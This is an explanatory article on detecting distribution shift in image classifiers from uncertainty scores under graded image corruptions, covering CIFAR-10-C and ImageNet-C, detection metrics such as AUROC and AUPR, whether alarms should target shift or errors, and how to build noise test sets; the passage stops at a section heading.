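# Detecting distribution shift from graded image corruptions: how uncertainty scores respond to mild and strong noise

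## What graded noise, uncertainty scores and shift detection are

Distribution shift detection is the task of noticing that the data reaching a trained model no longer resemble its training data. It is needed because an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, returns a class for every picture it receives, good or bad. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" for this reason. One remedy that takes little computation is to monitor the uncertainty in the classifier's outputs, which is expected to rise when the pictures get worse. Researchers usually test this by corrupting good pictures in steps and recording the uncertainty at each step.

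CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. A classifier trained on it might be given photographs of the same kind with Gaussian noise added, which means that every pixel value has been changed by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Cameras produce something similar in low light. The width of the bell curve sets the strength of the noise, and five widths give five steps. A person may hardly notice the grain at the first step but can see it clearly at the fifth. The noise doesn't change the correct class at any step.

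### Output probabilities and uncertainty scores

The last layer of such a classifier produces one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the ten results are positive and add up to one. For the clean frog, the classifier might assign 0.90 to "frog" and split the remaining 0.10 among the other classes. For the noisy frog, it might assign only 0.55 to "frog". Subtracting the largest probability from one gives a simple uncertainty score, here 0.10 for the clean picture and 0.45 for the noisy one. Other scores use the same ten numbers differently, but all of them should be higher when the prediction is less reliable.

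These probabilities can be high even when the classifier is wrong or the input is meaningless. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10 photographs that their classifier got wrong, the average was 80%. However, misclassified inputs and inputs unlike the training data tend to receive lower top probabilities than inputs the classifier gets right, so a score of 0.20 may be informative when compared with the usual scores of clean images. The clean images kept for this comparison are called the reference set.

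### Covariate shift and unknown classes

The noisy frog is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the correct labels stay the same. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal definition. If X is the image and Y is its label, P(X) differs between training and test, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, does not. With synthetic noise, the label stays the same because the experimenter copies it from the clean original, even if the noise is so strong that nobody could recognise the frog.

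Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, contrast the covariate shift caused by blurred lenses and degrading sensors with the case of an airplane shown to a classifier that has only the classes "cat" and "dog". The classifier may well label a blurred cat correctly, but it has no correct label for the airplane. Researchers call a change of classes semantic shift or concept shift, and many test sets combine it with covariate shift. Tian and colleagues classify noisy CIFAR-10 images as covariate shift and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, as concept shift. SVHN, a set of house-number images, differs from CIFAR-10 in both ways.

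Most work on "out-of-distribution detection" concerns unknown classes. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) found little or no consensus about covariate shift. In some benchmarks, such as the "full-spectrum" test in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), altered images of familiar classes count as normal, so an alarm on the noisy frog is an error. Results from such benchmarks do not carry over to a monitor meant to catch noise.

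### Detectors for one image and for many

A detector raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.25, the clean frog image above (0.10) passes and the noisy one (0.45) raises an alarm. The threshold usually comes from the reference set. If 95% of clean images score below 0.25, that threshold will flag about one clean image in twenty.

Single-image detection applies this rule to each picture alone. Window detection tests whether a group or stream of pictures comes from a different distribution than the reference set. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector holds a sample of clean data and continually receives the latest k inputs. In a simple version, the detector computes the uncertainty score of every image in both groups and then applies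 a two-sample test, which calculates how often two groups from the same distribution would differ by at least as much as these do. If that would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, the detector raises an alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues ran tests of this sort with 10 to 10,000 test images. They added Gaussian noise at three strengths to a tenth, half or all of the images. The share of noisy images is relevant only when the detector judges a window of images together, because a window can be partly clean. A weak shift in every image also differs from a strong shift in a few.

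The two tasks serve different needs, and a method that succeeds at one may fail at the other. An alarm raised on a window of images does not identify the bad ones, and Rabanser and colleagues say their framework cannot decide whether any given sample is out of distribution. Bar-Shalom and colleagues showed that single-image methods that take little compute can miss a change in the population. An operator who wants to withhold doubtful predictions one by one needs single-image detection, while one who wants to know that a lens needs cleaning can wait for a window to fill.

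### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most experiments with graded noise use two public sets of altered images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four families:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
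- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 conditions, and their creators describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing". They added one spare type per family for tuning and validation, so that methods need not be fitted to the main 15. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. With the spare types, it holds 19 × 5 × 10,000 = 950,000 images, the total given on rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* page. Every severity uses the same photographs, so a difference in score between the clean set and a noisy one comes from the noise, not from a change of subject.

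Hendrycks and Dietterich built these sets to measure robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on poor images. For their main statistic, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, because some types of corruption are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Severity levels therefore rank images only within one type of corruption, and the design does not ensure that severity 3 fog is as easy to detect as severity 3 Gaussian noise.

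Researchers later began using graded corruptions to study detection. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 types of corruption at five levels and examined whether classifiers' uncertainty increased with their errors. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used CIFAR-10-C to test a detector of data drift. A year later, Tian and colleagues used it as a scale of increasing covariate shift, noting that its original purpose was robustness. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) tested for both the presence of corruption and its severity. Detection has the opposite goal to robustness, since an ideal detector reacts to noise as soon as it appears, whereas an ideal robust classifier gives the same answer whatever the noise.

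### False alarms, power and the summary measures

To define the usual measures, suppose four clean images have uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55, and four noisy images have scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. The noisy images are the "positives", the ones to detect.

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images, or clean windows, that the detector wrongly flags. At a threshold of 0.25, it flags one of four clean images, so the false-alarm rate is 25%. Power is the probability of flagging a real shift at a fixed false-alarm rate. The same threshold catches three of four noisy images, so the power is 75% at a false-alarm rate of 25%. Similarly, a detector that raises an alarm on 10 of 200 clean windows and 150 of 200 noisy windows has a false-alarm rate of 5% and an estimated power of 75%. Power is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that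 always raises an alarm has 100% power but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

A 5% false alarm rate per window gives a better than 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent clean windows. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, therefore control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on. Keeping that probability to 5% is much stricter than allowing a 5% rate per window.

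FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the shifted images, so lower is better. With only four noisy images, the threshold must catch all four, which puts it just below 0.15. Two of the four clean images then score above it, and FPR95 is 50%. Some papers reverse the roles. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for example, counts clean images as positives, so its figure is the share of foreign images that pass as clean when 95% of clean ones do. With the same eight scores, all four clean images pass only if the threshold is above 0.55. Three of the four noisy images then pass too, so the reversed figure is 75%.

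AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random shifted image scores higher than a random clean one. The example has four clean and four noisy images, which make 16 pairs. The noisy image scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random score gives 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gives 1. Swapping the clean and noisy labels and negating the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

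AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of shifted images that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each noisy image and average these values. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and the average is 0.77.

AUPR depends on the mix of clean and noisy images because precision compares the number of correct alarms with the number of false ones. If every clean score in the example occurred three times, there would be 12 clean images and still 4 noisy ones. The detector would tell the two apart just as well, but each threshold would produce three times as many false alarms.

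| Measure | 4 clean, 4 noisy | 12 clean, 4 noisy |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at threshold 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| Power at threshold 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision at threshold 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| AUPR | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| AUPR expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.25 |

AUPR depends on the proportion of positives in the test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, with about two scenes for every CIFAR-10 image. The AUROC was 95%. The AUPR was 97% with the scenes as positives, where chance is 67%, and 89% with the CIFAR-10 images as positives, where chance is 33%. An AUPR on CIFAR-10-C can also look high because of the class proportions. If an experimenter pools all five severities of one corruption and tests them against the 10,000 clean originals, five images in six are noisy,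 so an uninformative score reaches an AUPR of about 83% with the noisy images as positives.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that context determines whether AUPR's dependence on the class mix is desirable. An operator who expects one bad image in a hundred has good reason to care about precision at that mix. In a benchmark, though, the experimenter chooses the mix, and an AUPR is hard to interpret if the mix isn't reported.

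### Noise strength and detector quality

One question about any uncertainty score is how it responds as the noise gets stronger. Ovadia and colleagues describe the ideal as uncertainty that rises as accuracy falls, but a score may not behave that way. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* used a score that measures how much the classifier's output changes after a second network reconstructs the image. Among images where corruption had harmed the prediction, the average score fell slightly as severity rose.

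A detector can score well because it is good or because the shift is easy to detect. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compares seven methods on CIFAR-10-C, averaging over 19 corruption types. The plain softmax score's AUPR rises from 56.4% at severity 1 to 75.0% at severity 5, although the method is unchanged. The best of the seven methods reaches 59.01% at severity 1, and the worst reaches the same figure at severity 2.

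## Deciding what an alarm should mean

A score that barely separates mildly noisy images from clean ones looks like a failure if every noisy image should raise an alarm. But the classifier may still get most of those images right, and an operator may not want to hear about them. Whoever tests a detector therefore has to decide beforehand what it ought to flag. Researchers have used three targets:

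- Any change in the inputs: the detector should flag every image that comes from a different distribution than the reference set, whatever the classifier makes of it.
- A harmful shift: the detector should raise an alarm when the classifier's accuracy on incoming images has fallen by more than a stated tolerance.
- A wrong prediction: the detector should flag each image that the classifier gets wrong, whether the image is noisy or clean.

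The classifier still labels the noisy frog described earlier correctly, though with a probability of only 0.55. A detector of input changes should flag this image, while a detector of wrong predictions should not. The harmful-shift target doesn't apply to a single image, because accuracy is measured over a group. If the noise has cut a group's accuracy from 94% to 92% and the tolerance is five percentage points, a harmful-shift detector should not raise an alarm.

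The differences are easier to see with more images. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of 1,000 clean images and 80% of 1,000 noisy ones.

| Target | Correct alarms on the noisy images | Correct alarms on the clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the inputs | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wrong prediction | 200 | 60 |
| Harmful shift, tolerance 5 points | one, for the whole group | none |
| Harmful shift, tolerance 20 points | none | none |

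A perfect shift detector flags all 1,000 noisy images, but the model classifies 800 of them correctly. It also misses the 60 errors on clean images. A perfect error detector is poor at detecting shift. It flags 20% of the noisy images and 6% of the clean ones, so its AUROC for telling noisy from clean is 0.57, not far above the chance level of 0.5.

### The case for judging monitors on errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, so researchers should judge it by how well it detects them. They call this task "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of images it classifies correctly. In their view, detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for this task, and the proxy is unnecessary in a benchmark, where the experimenter has the labels and can check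 which predictions are wrong.

They also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. As an example, they brightened a set of CIFAR-10 test images in steps and passed them to a ResNet-34, a common type of image network. The network's accuracy is 0.937 on the unaltered images (factor 1) and falls to 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4. No step is an obvious boundary, and it is unclear whether the images at factor 2 should count as out of distribution when the network still gets more than 80% of them right. At the bright end even the correct label becomes doubtful, and they ask whether one washed-out image of a dog still counts as a dog.

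These accuracies also show how the conflict between targets depends on the strength of the shift. Suppose a perfect shift detector receives equal numbers of original and brightened images. It flags every brightened image and no original images, so the accuracies determine how well it would detect errors.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Alarms that fall on wrong predictions | Share of all errors caught |
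|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 91% |

The model misclassifies most flagged images when the shift is strong, so detecting shift and detecting errors largely agree as targets. But four in five alarms fall on correct predictions when the shift is mild, so the choice of target matters most at low severities, where detection is also hardest.

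To see whether the problem arises in practice, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of clean images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine shifted sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the clean images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They used the 27 pairings with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, and compared six monitors across the resulting 54 scenarios. Four of the monitors computed a score from the classifier's outputs and two used its internal features.

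One study first tested how well an imaginary monitor would catch a network's errors if it always correctly identified whether an image came from the clean set or the shifted one. Even when the shifted images belonged to new classes, the monitor's median recall was below 0.93, so in most of those scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on clean images. Recall was worse for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision was always 1 for new classes, since the network cannot classify them correctly, but it was considerably lower for the other shifts because the monitor rejected many correct predictions.

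The ranking of the six real monitors also depended on whether the task was to catch errors or to detect shifted data. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features fall outside the range seen in training, was clearly the most cautious monitor for errors, with the highest recall, but it did not stand out for shifted data. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, was clearest for errors. A researcher who chose an error monitor by its shift-detection results could therefore pick the wrong one.

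What a monitor is meant to detect can even affect how to fit it. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and there is no reason to fit an error monitor on those as examples of normal data. When the researchers left such images out, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68.

The study is good evidence that the targets differ, but weaker evidence about graded noise. Only nine of the 27 sets are covariate shifts, none of those nine uses noise, and each has a single strength. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers also chose the value that worked best on the test data, which an operator could not do.

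In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) use small Gaussian noise as an example of a shift that a detector should not reject, because the classifier can still handle the image. They set the threshold from training images that the classifier gets right. They count it as a mistake to reject an image that the classifier gets right or to accept one that it gets wrong. With 45 classifiers and eight test sets, including ImageNet-C, they found no method that consistently beat the top softmax probability by a significant margin.

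Their results also depend heavily on which clean images count as normal. When they counted all ImageNet validation images as normal and used photographs of new classes as the shifted data, the softmax score's FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When they counted only the correctly classified validation images as normal, the softmax score was 16.55% better. Softmax uncertainty tends to be high for clean images that the classifier gets wrong. This worsens the score's FPR95 in the first comparison, even though an operator might well want those images flagged.

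In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) define the target relative to the deployed classifier. A detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest. They point out that simpler rules are special cases. Rejecting every corrupted image and accepting every clean one would be right if the classifier erred on all corrupted images and no clean ones, and accepting every image would be right if it never erred on either kind, but real classifiers fall between these extremes. In their experiments, the softmax score often outperformed newer methods at finding errors on clean and shifted images, and errors on shifted images were easier to find when the classifier was more robust.

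Error-based measures need careful interpretation when noise increases in steps. Zhu and colleagues report the share of images on which the detector decides wrongly. A detector that never raises an alarm would be wrong on only 20% of the 1,000 noisy images in the example above, because the classifier is right on the other 80%. Averly and Chao use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for picking out the correctly classified images among the shifted ones. The silent detector would get an F1 score of 0.89. Both figures would get worse as the noise got stronger and accuracy fell, even though the detector hadn't changed. An AUROC that compares wrong with right predictions at a single severity doesn't have this problem, and a silent detector would score 0.5 on it.

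### Benchmarks that disagree about the label

Public benchmarks differ on whether covariate-shifted images should count as out of distribution. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the 2020 method Generalized ODIN brought covariate shift into this field, and its evaluation counted every covariate-shifted image as out of distribution. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argued that this contradicts the purpose of machine learning, since a model should generalise beyond its training data. It therefore introduced the full-spectrum setting, in which these images count as normal.

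*OpenOOD v1.5* adopted this setting for its ImageNet benchmarks, on the grounds that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. That rule is hard to reconcile with the paper's formal definition, under which a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its images fall where the reference distribution has practically none. Heavily noisy photographs would probably qualify, because a clean collection contains almost no pictures with that much grain. The benchmark still treats them as in-distribution because of their labels.

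*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces BROAD, a benchmark built around ImageNet that applies the opposite rule. One of its five types of shift consists of four ImageNet-C corruptions, all at severity 5. In the main test, a detector should flag every corrupted image. A detector that flags 75% of noisy images would therefore have 75% power in BROAD, but a 75% false-alarm rate on those images in a full-spectrum test.

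BROAD's second test, for errors, compares corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong with clean images that it gets right, and leaves out the rest. The table gives the AUROC of two scores on a ResNet-50 in both tests. The Mahalanobis score, here averaged over the network's layers, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

| Corruption at severity 5 | Accuracy | Softmax, shift | Softmax, errors | Mahalanobis, shift | Mahalanobis, errors |
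|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.7% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Defocus blur | 15.0% | 94.1% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 87.6% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Brightness | 55.6% | 70.3% | 92.8% | 74.0% | 75.2% |

With Gaussian noise this strong, the network misclassifies 94% of the images. The noisy images and the misclassified ones are therefore nearly the same set, so it hardly matters whether an alarm is meant to detect noise or errors. Under the brightness corruption, more than half of the predictions are still correct, and the softmax score looks mediocre at detecting shift but good at detecting errors. The Mahalanobis score is about equally weak at both.

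Part of the softmax score's gain comes from the design of the error test. The test leaves out brightened images that the network gets right and the roughly one quarter of clean images that it gets wrong. Both groups make high and low uncertainty harder to tell apart. An operator's image stream would contain them, so the 92.8% probably overstates how well the score would find errors in practice.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that the methods kept much the same relative performance in both tests, and suggest that there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other. This pair of scores is an exception on the ResNet-50. Averaged over the four corruptions, the Mahalanobis score is better at detecting shifts (89.4% against 86.7%) but worse at detecting errors (89.9% against 95.9%). On a Vision Transformer, a different type of network, it is better at both. We can't tell from BROAD how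 far the two goals diverge when the noise is mild, because all its corruptions are at full strength.

Papers on new detection methods still often report results only for new classes. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report an average AUROC of 90.24% for their method with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The shifted test sets contain other objects, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, but no corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which introduced a test set of realistic changes in environment and camera sensor, calls for a well-defined score that handles both kinds of shift.

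### The case for detecting the shift itself

The argument that an alarm should signal wrong predictions assumes that only the classifier's predictions matter. Viviers and colleagues, who work on medical and other imaging, focus on the camera instead. In some specialised applications, a change in image statistics can mean that the system is failing, and the operator needs to know this regardless of how one classifier performs on the images. A robust classifier may keep giving correct answers while a sensor deteriorates, and a detector meant only to flag wrong predictions would then be correct to raise no alarm.

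They criticize Averly and Chao's proposal for giving each classifier its own criteria for rejecting data, since these criteria may vary widely even on the same dataset. They also object that it requires a robust trained classifier, so it doesn't help someone whose main aim is to find the shift. Their own detector learns the fine detail of clean images directly and needs no classifier.

Results in BROAD support the first criticism. On the same images with severity 5 Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 classifies 5.7% correctly and the Vision Transformer 42.9%. An error benchmark built from these images would therefore require alarms on 94% of them with one network and 57% with the other. Replacing the classifier would change which images should trigger an alarm, so a detector's old results would no longer apply. Updating a labeled benchmark takes little work, since the experimenter only has to rerun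 the predictions. The objection is more serious when several classifiers share a camera, because whether the camera is faulty does not depend on which classifier is used.

If the goal is to detect the shift itself, an uncertainty score detects it only indirectly, because the score responds to noise only to the extent that the noise makes the classifier less certain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that scores taken from a classifier measure its uncertainty or how unusual an image's features are, and that neither is the same as whether the image came from the training distribution. A low AUROC for an uncertainty score at severity 1 may therefore mean that the classifier copes well with the noise.

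The right target for an alarm, like the choice between single images and windows, depends on what the operator can do in response. A perfect detector of mild noise would waste most of a human reviewer's time, because most of the images it flagged would be classified correctly. But whoever maintains the camera has reason to want the earliest sign of change, even if every prediction is still correct. Retraining a classifier takes substantial resources, so a harmful shift is the natural trigger for it.

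### Detecting harmful shift without labels

An operator could easily detect harmful shift by tracking accuracy if the correct labels arrived with the images, but labels usually arrive late or never. Ordinary two-sample tests don't need labels, but they cannot distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to make that distinction without labels by training a second model to estimate the original model's errors.

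The second model can be inaccurate as long as it gives most of the large errors higher estimates than the small ones. The method uses labelled clean data to choose two cut-offs, one that defines a large true error and one for the estimate. It looks for the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping the share of flagged cases whose true error is small (false discoveries) below a limit such as 20%. Once the classifier is in use, the method tracks the share of inputs whose estimate exceeds the cut-off. It raises an alarm when that share, after corrections for false discoveries and sampling error, exceeds the clean error rate by more than the tolerance. The correction for sampling error accounts for continuous checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

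This guarantee assumes that false discoveries make up no larger a share of all inputs in use than they did in the clean data, and mild noise could break that assumption. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 6% of clean images and the tolerance is five points, so the limit is 11%. The second model flags 6% of clean images, of which two points are correct predictions. On a noisy stream it flags 24%. Subtracting the two points gives an error rate of at least 22%, well above the limit (leaving aside the margins for sampling error). But noise can make a classifier less confident without making it wrong, as with the frog at 0.55. If 15 of the 24 points were correct predictions, only nine points would be errors. The true error rate might then be 10%, and the alarm would be false.

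Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly. Their main experiments did not include graded image noise. In one, they trained a network on photographs of celebrities and then fed it more and more pictures of blond men, on whom it did poorly. Although the second model was a weak predictor of error, the method behaved almost as it would have with the true errors.

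They also generated 7,273 shifts in four sets of tabular data, mostly by bringing back kinds of cases that they had largely left out of training. Using the true errors and a tolerance of zero, a test for an increase in large errors found 2,971 of these shifts harmful, while a test for an increase in the average error found only 1,218, so "harmful" needs a definition as much as "shifted" does. Without labels, their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

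Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while averaging the estimated errors detected 1%. The method detected shifts on average about 430 cases after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

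## Building test sets with graded noise

Testing a shift detector requires images with a known amount of shift. An experimenter can make them by adding noise of chosen strengths to labelled photographs. This also involves choosing a type of noise, a file format and a way to divide the photographs into clean and noisy groups. A mistake in any of these choices can cause the detector to respond to something other than the noise.

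### Types of noise

Gaussian noise has the simplest formula. For each colour value x of each pixel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), the noisy value is

x' = clip(x + σε)

Here ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The clip function sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If x = 0.50, σ = 0.10 and ε = −1.2, then x' = 0.38. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it needs 3,072 separate draws of ε. Every photograph needs its own draws, because a detector could find a repeated noise pattern by averaging the images.

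*ConwayNet* (2026) gives formulas for the shot and impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles. It replaces each pixel value x with x' = clip(k/c), where k is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean cx. The constant c is the average count for a fully bright value, so a smaller c means stronger noise. The standard deviation of k/c is √(x/c), so bright areas become noisier than dark ones and pure black doesn't change. Impulse noise replaces a chosen share of the values, half with 0 and half with 1.

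The noise type should match the fault the operator expects. Gaussian and shot noise resemble the effects of poor light, while Hendrycks and Dietterich note that impulse noise can come from bit errors.

### Gaussian noise levels in one unit

Severity numbers have no unit, so comparing data sets requires the σ that each number stands for. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the released ImageNet-C code in which the noise levels depend on image size. CIFAR-10 images are in the group of up to 32 pixels, and ImageNet-C's 224-pixel images are in the group of 65 or more. The first five Gaussian levels in *ConwayNet* match the values for the larger group. Multiplying σ by 255 converts it to the brightness scale used in image files.

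| Severity | CIFAR-10-C, 0–1 scale | CIFAR-10-C, 0–255 scale | ImageNet-C, 0–1 scale | ImageNet-C, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 10.2 | 0.08 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 15.3 | 0.12 | 30.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 0.18 | 45.9 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 23.0 | 0.26 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 25.5 | 0.38 | 96.9 |

The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is as strong as severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C.

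*Failing Loudly* uses noise with σ = 1 (small), 10 (medium) and 100 (large). These values make sense only on the 0–255 scale. On a 0–1 scale, σ = 1 would turn about 60% of mid-grey values pure black or white, yet the paper's best method detected this noise in only a tenth of trials with 10,000 images. Dividing by 255 gives 0.004, 0.039 and 0.39. The small noise is a tenth as strong as severity 1 in CIFAR-10-C, the mildest level, and the medium noise is close to that level. The large noise is slightly stronger than severity 5 in ImageNet-C. All five CIFAR-10-C levels lie between medium and large.

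The same σ produces a different shift in images of different sizes, because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are similar and averaging them reduces noise. Averaging n independent draws divides σ by √n. Shrinking an image from 224 to 32 pixels on a side averages blocks of 49 pixels, so it divides σ by 7, from 0.38 to 0.054 if we ignore clipping. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which describes ImageNet-C, reports that results on corrupted 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

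The steps are also uneven. In ImageNet-C, each step multiplies σ by about 1.5. In CIFAR-10-C, σ rises by 0.02 per step up to severity 3 and by 0.01 after that. If an uncertainty score rises in exact proportion to σ, its curve against the severity number will flatten after severity 3 on CIFAR-10-C and bend upwards on ImageNet-C. Plotting the score against σ removes both effects.

Neither data set has Gaussian noise weaker than σ = 0.04, so testing for the earliest sign of a failing camera requires adding milder steps. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), a study of the features inside image networks, used σ = 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. A fine grid helps locate the noise level where detection begins. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on an online retailer's data with one weak and one strong setting for each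 kind of drift. They found that their two best tests worked only at the strong setting, and they call for future tests with a grid of intensities.

### Clipping, rounding and normalisation

Without clipping, some noisy values would lie outside the range of any image file, and a detector could recognise the noise by those values alone. But clipping also leaves traces. *On the influence of clipping in lossless predictive and wavelet coding* (2023) calculates the distribution of pixel values in an evenly grey image after Gaussian noise and clipping, and finds peaks at 0 and 255. About 19% of mid-grey values reach either end of the range when σ = 0.38, but almost none do when σ = 0.10.

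Clipping also changes average brightness. Half the noise draws for a black pixel are negative, and clipping sets the resulting values to zero, so the pixel's average value rises by about 0.4σ, or 0.15 at σ = 0.38. White pixels darken by the same amount, so the difference between black and white shrinks by about 30%. A detector that responds to severity 5 in ImageNet-C may therefore be responding partly to lost contrast.

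Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the noisy values need rounding. The protocol in *ConwayNet* rounds them down. This darkens noisy images by half a level on average but doesn't change clean ones, whose values are already whole numbers. Half a level hardly matters next to that paper's mildest noise, which has a standard deviation of 20 levels, but it would matter for the smallest noise in *Failing Loudly*, which has a standard deviation of one level. Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids the problem.

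Most classifiers also normalise their input by subtracting the average of the training pixels and dividing by their standard deviation. The noise has to be added before this step. If the standard deviation is 0.25, noise of σ = 0.10 added afterwards amounts to only 0.025 on the original scale.

### Severity numbers across corruption types

The noise formulas allow a comparison of the three types at equal severity. The table gives the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) of a mid-grey value before clipping.

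| Noise | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.380 |
| Shot | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.408 |
| Impulse | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.260 |

By this measure, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are roughly equal at severity 1 of ImageNet-C, but at severity 5 impulse noise is much weaker than the other two. The comparison also depends on how bright the photographs are. At severity 1, shot noise changes a mid-grey value more than the other two do, but it changes a dark value of 0.1 the least, by only 0.04. Noise types with the same average change can also affect an image differently. At this severity, Gaussian noise alters nearly every value slightly, while impulse noise alters 3% of them drastically.

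Blur, fog and compression have no σ. Their severities depend on settings such as blur radius or JPEG quality, which the code does not put on a common scale. A corruption can also change direction as severity rises. In the YAMLE copy, "saturate" weakens colours at severities 1 and 2 and strengthens them from severity 3 on. The effect on a classifier also differs between corruption types, as the ResNet-50's accuracies in BROAD showed.

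### Four ways to set the scale

An experimenter who wants comparable steps between noise levels can define the steps by the noise parameter, the change in the image, the distance in a network's feature space, or a classifier's loss of accuracy.

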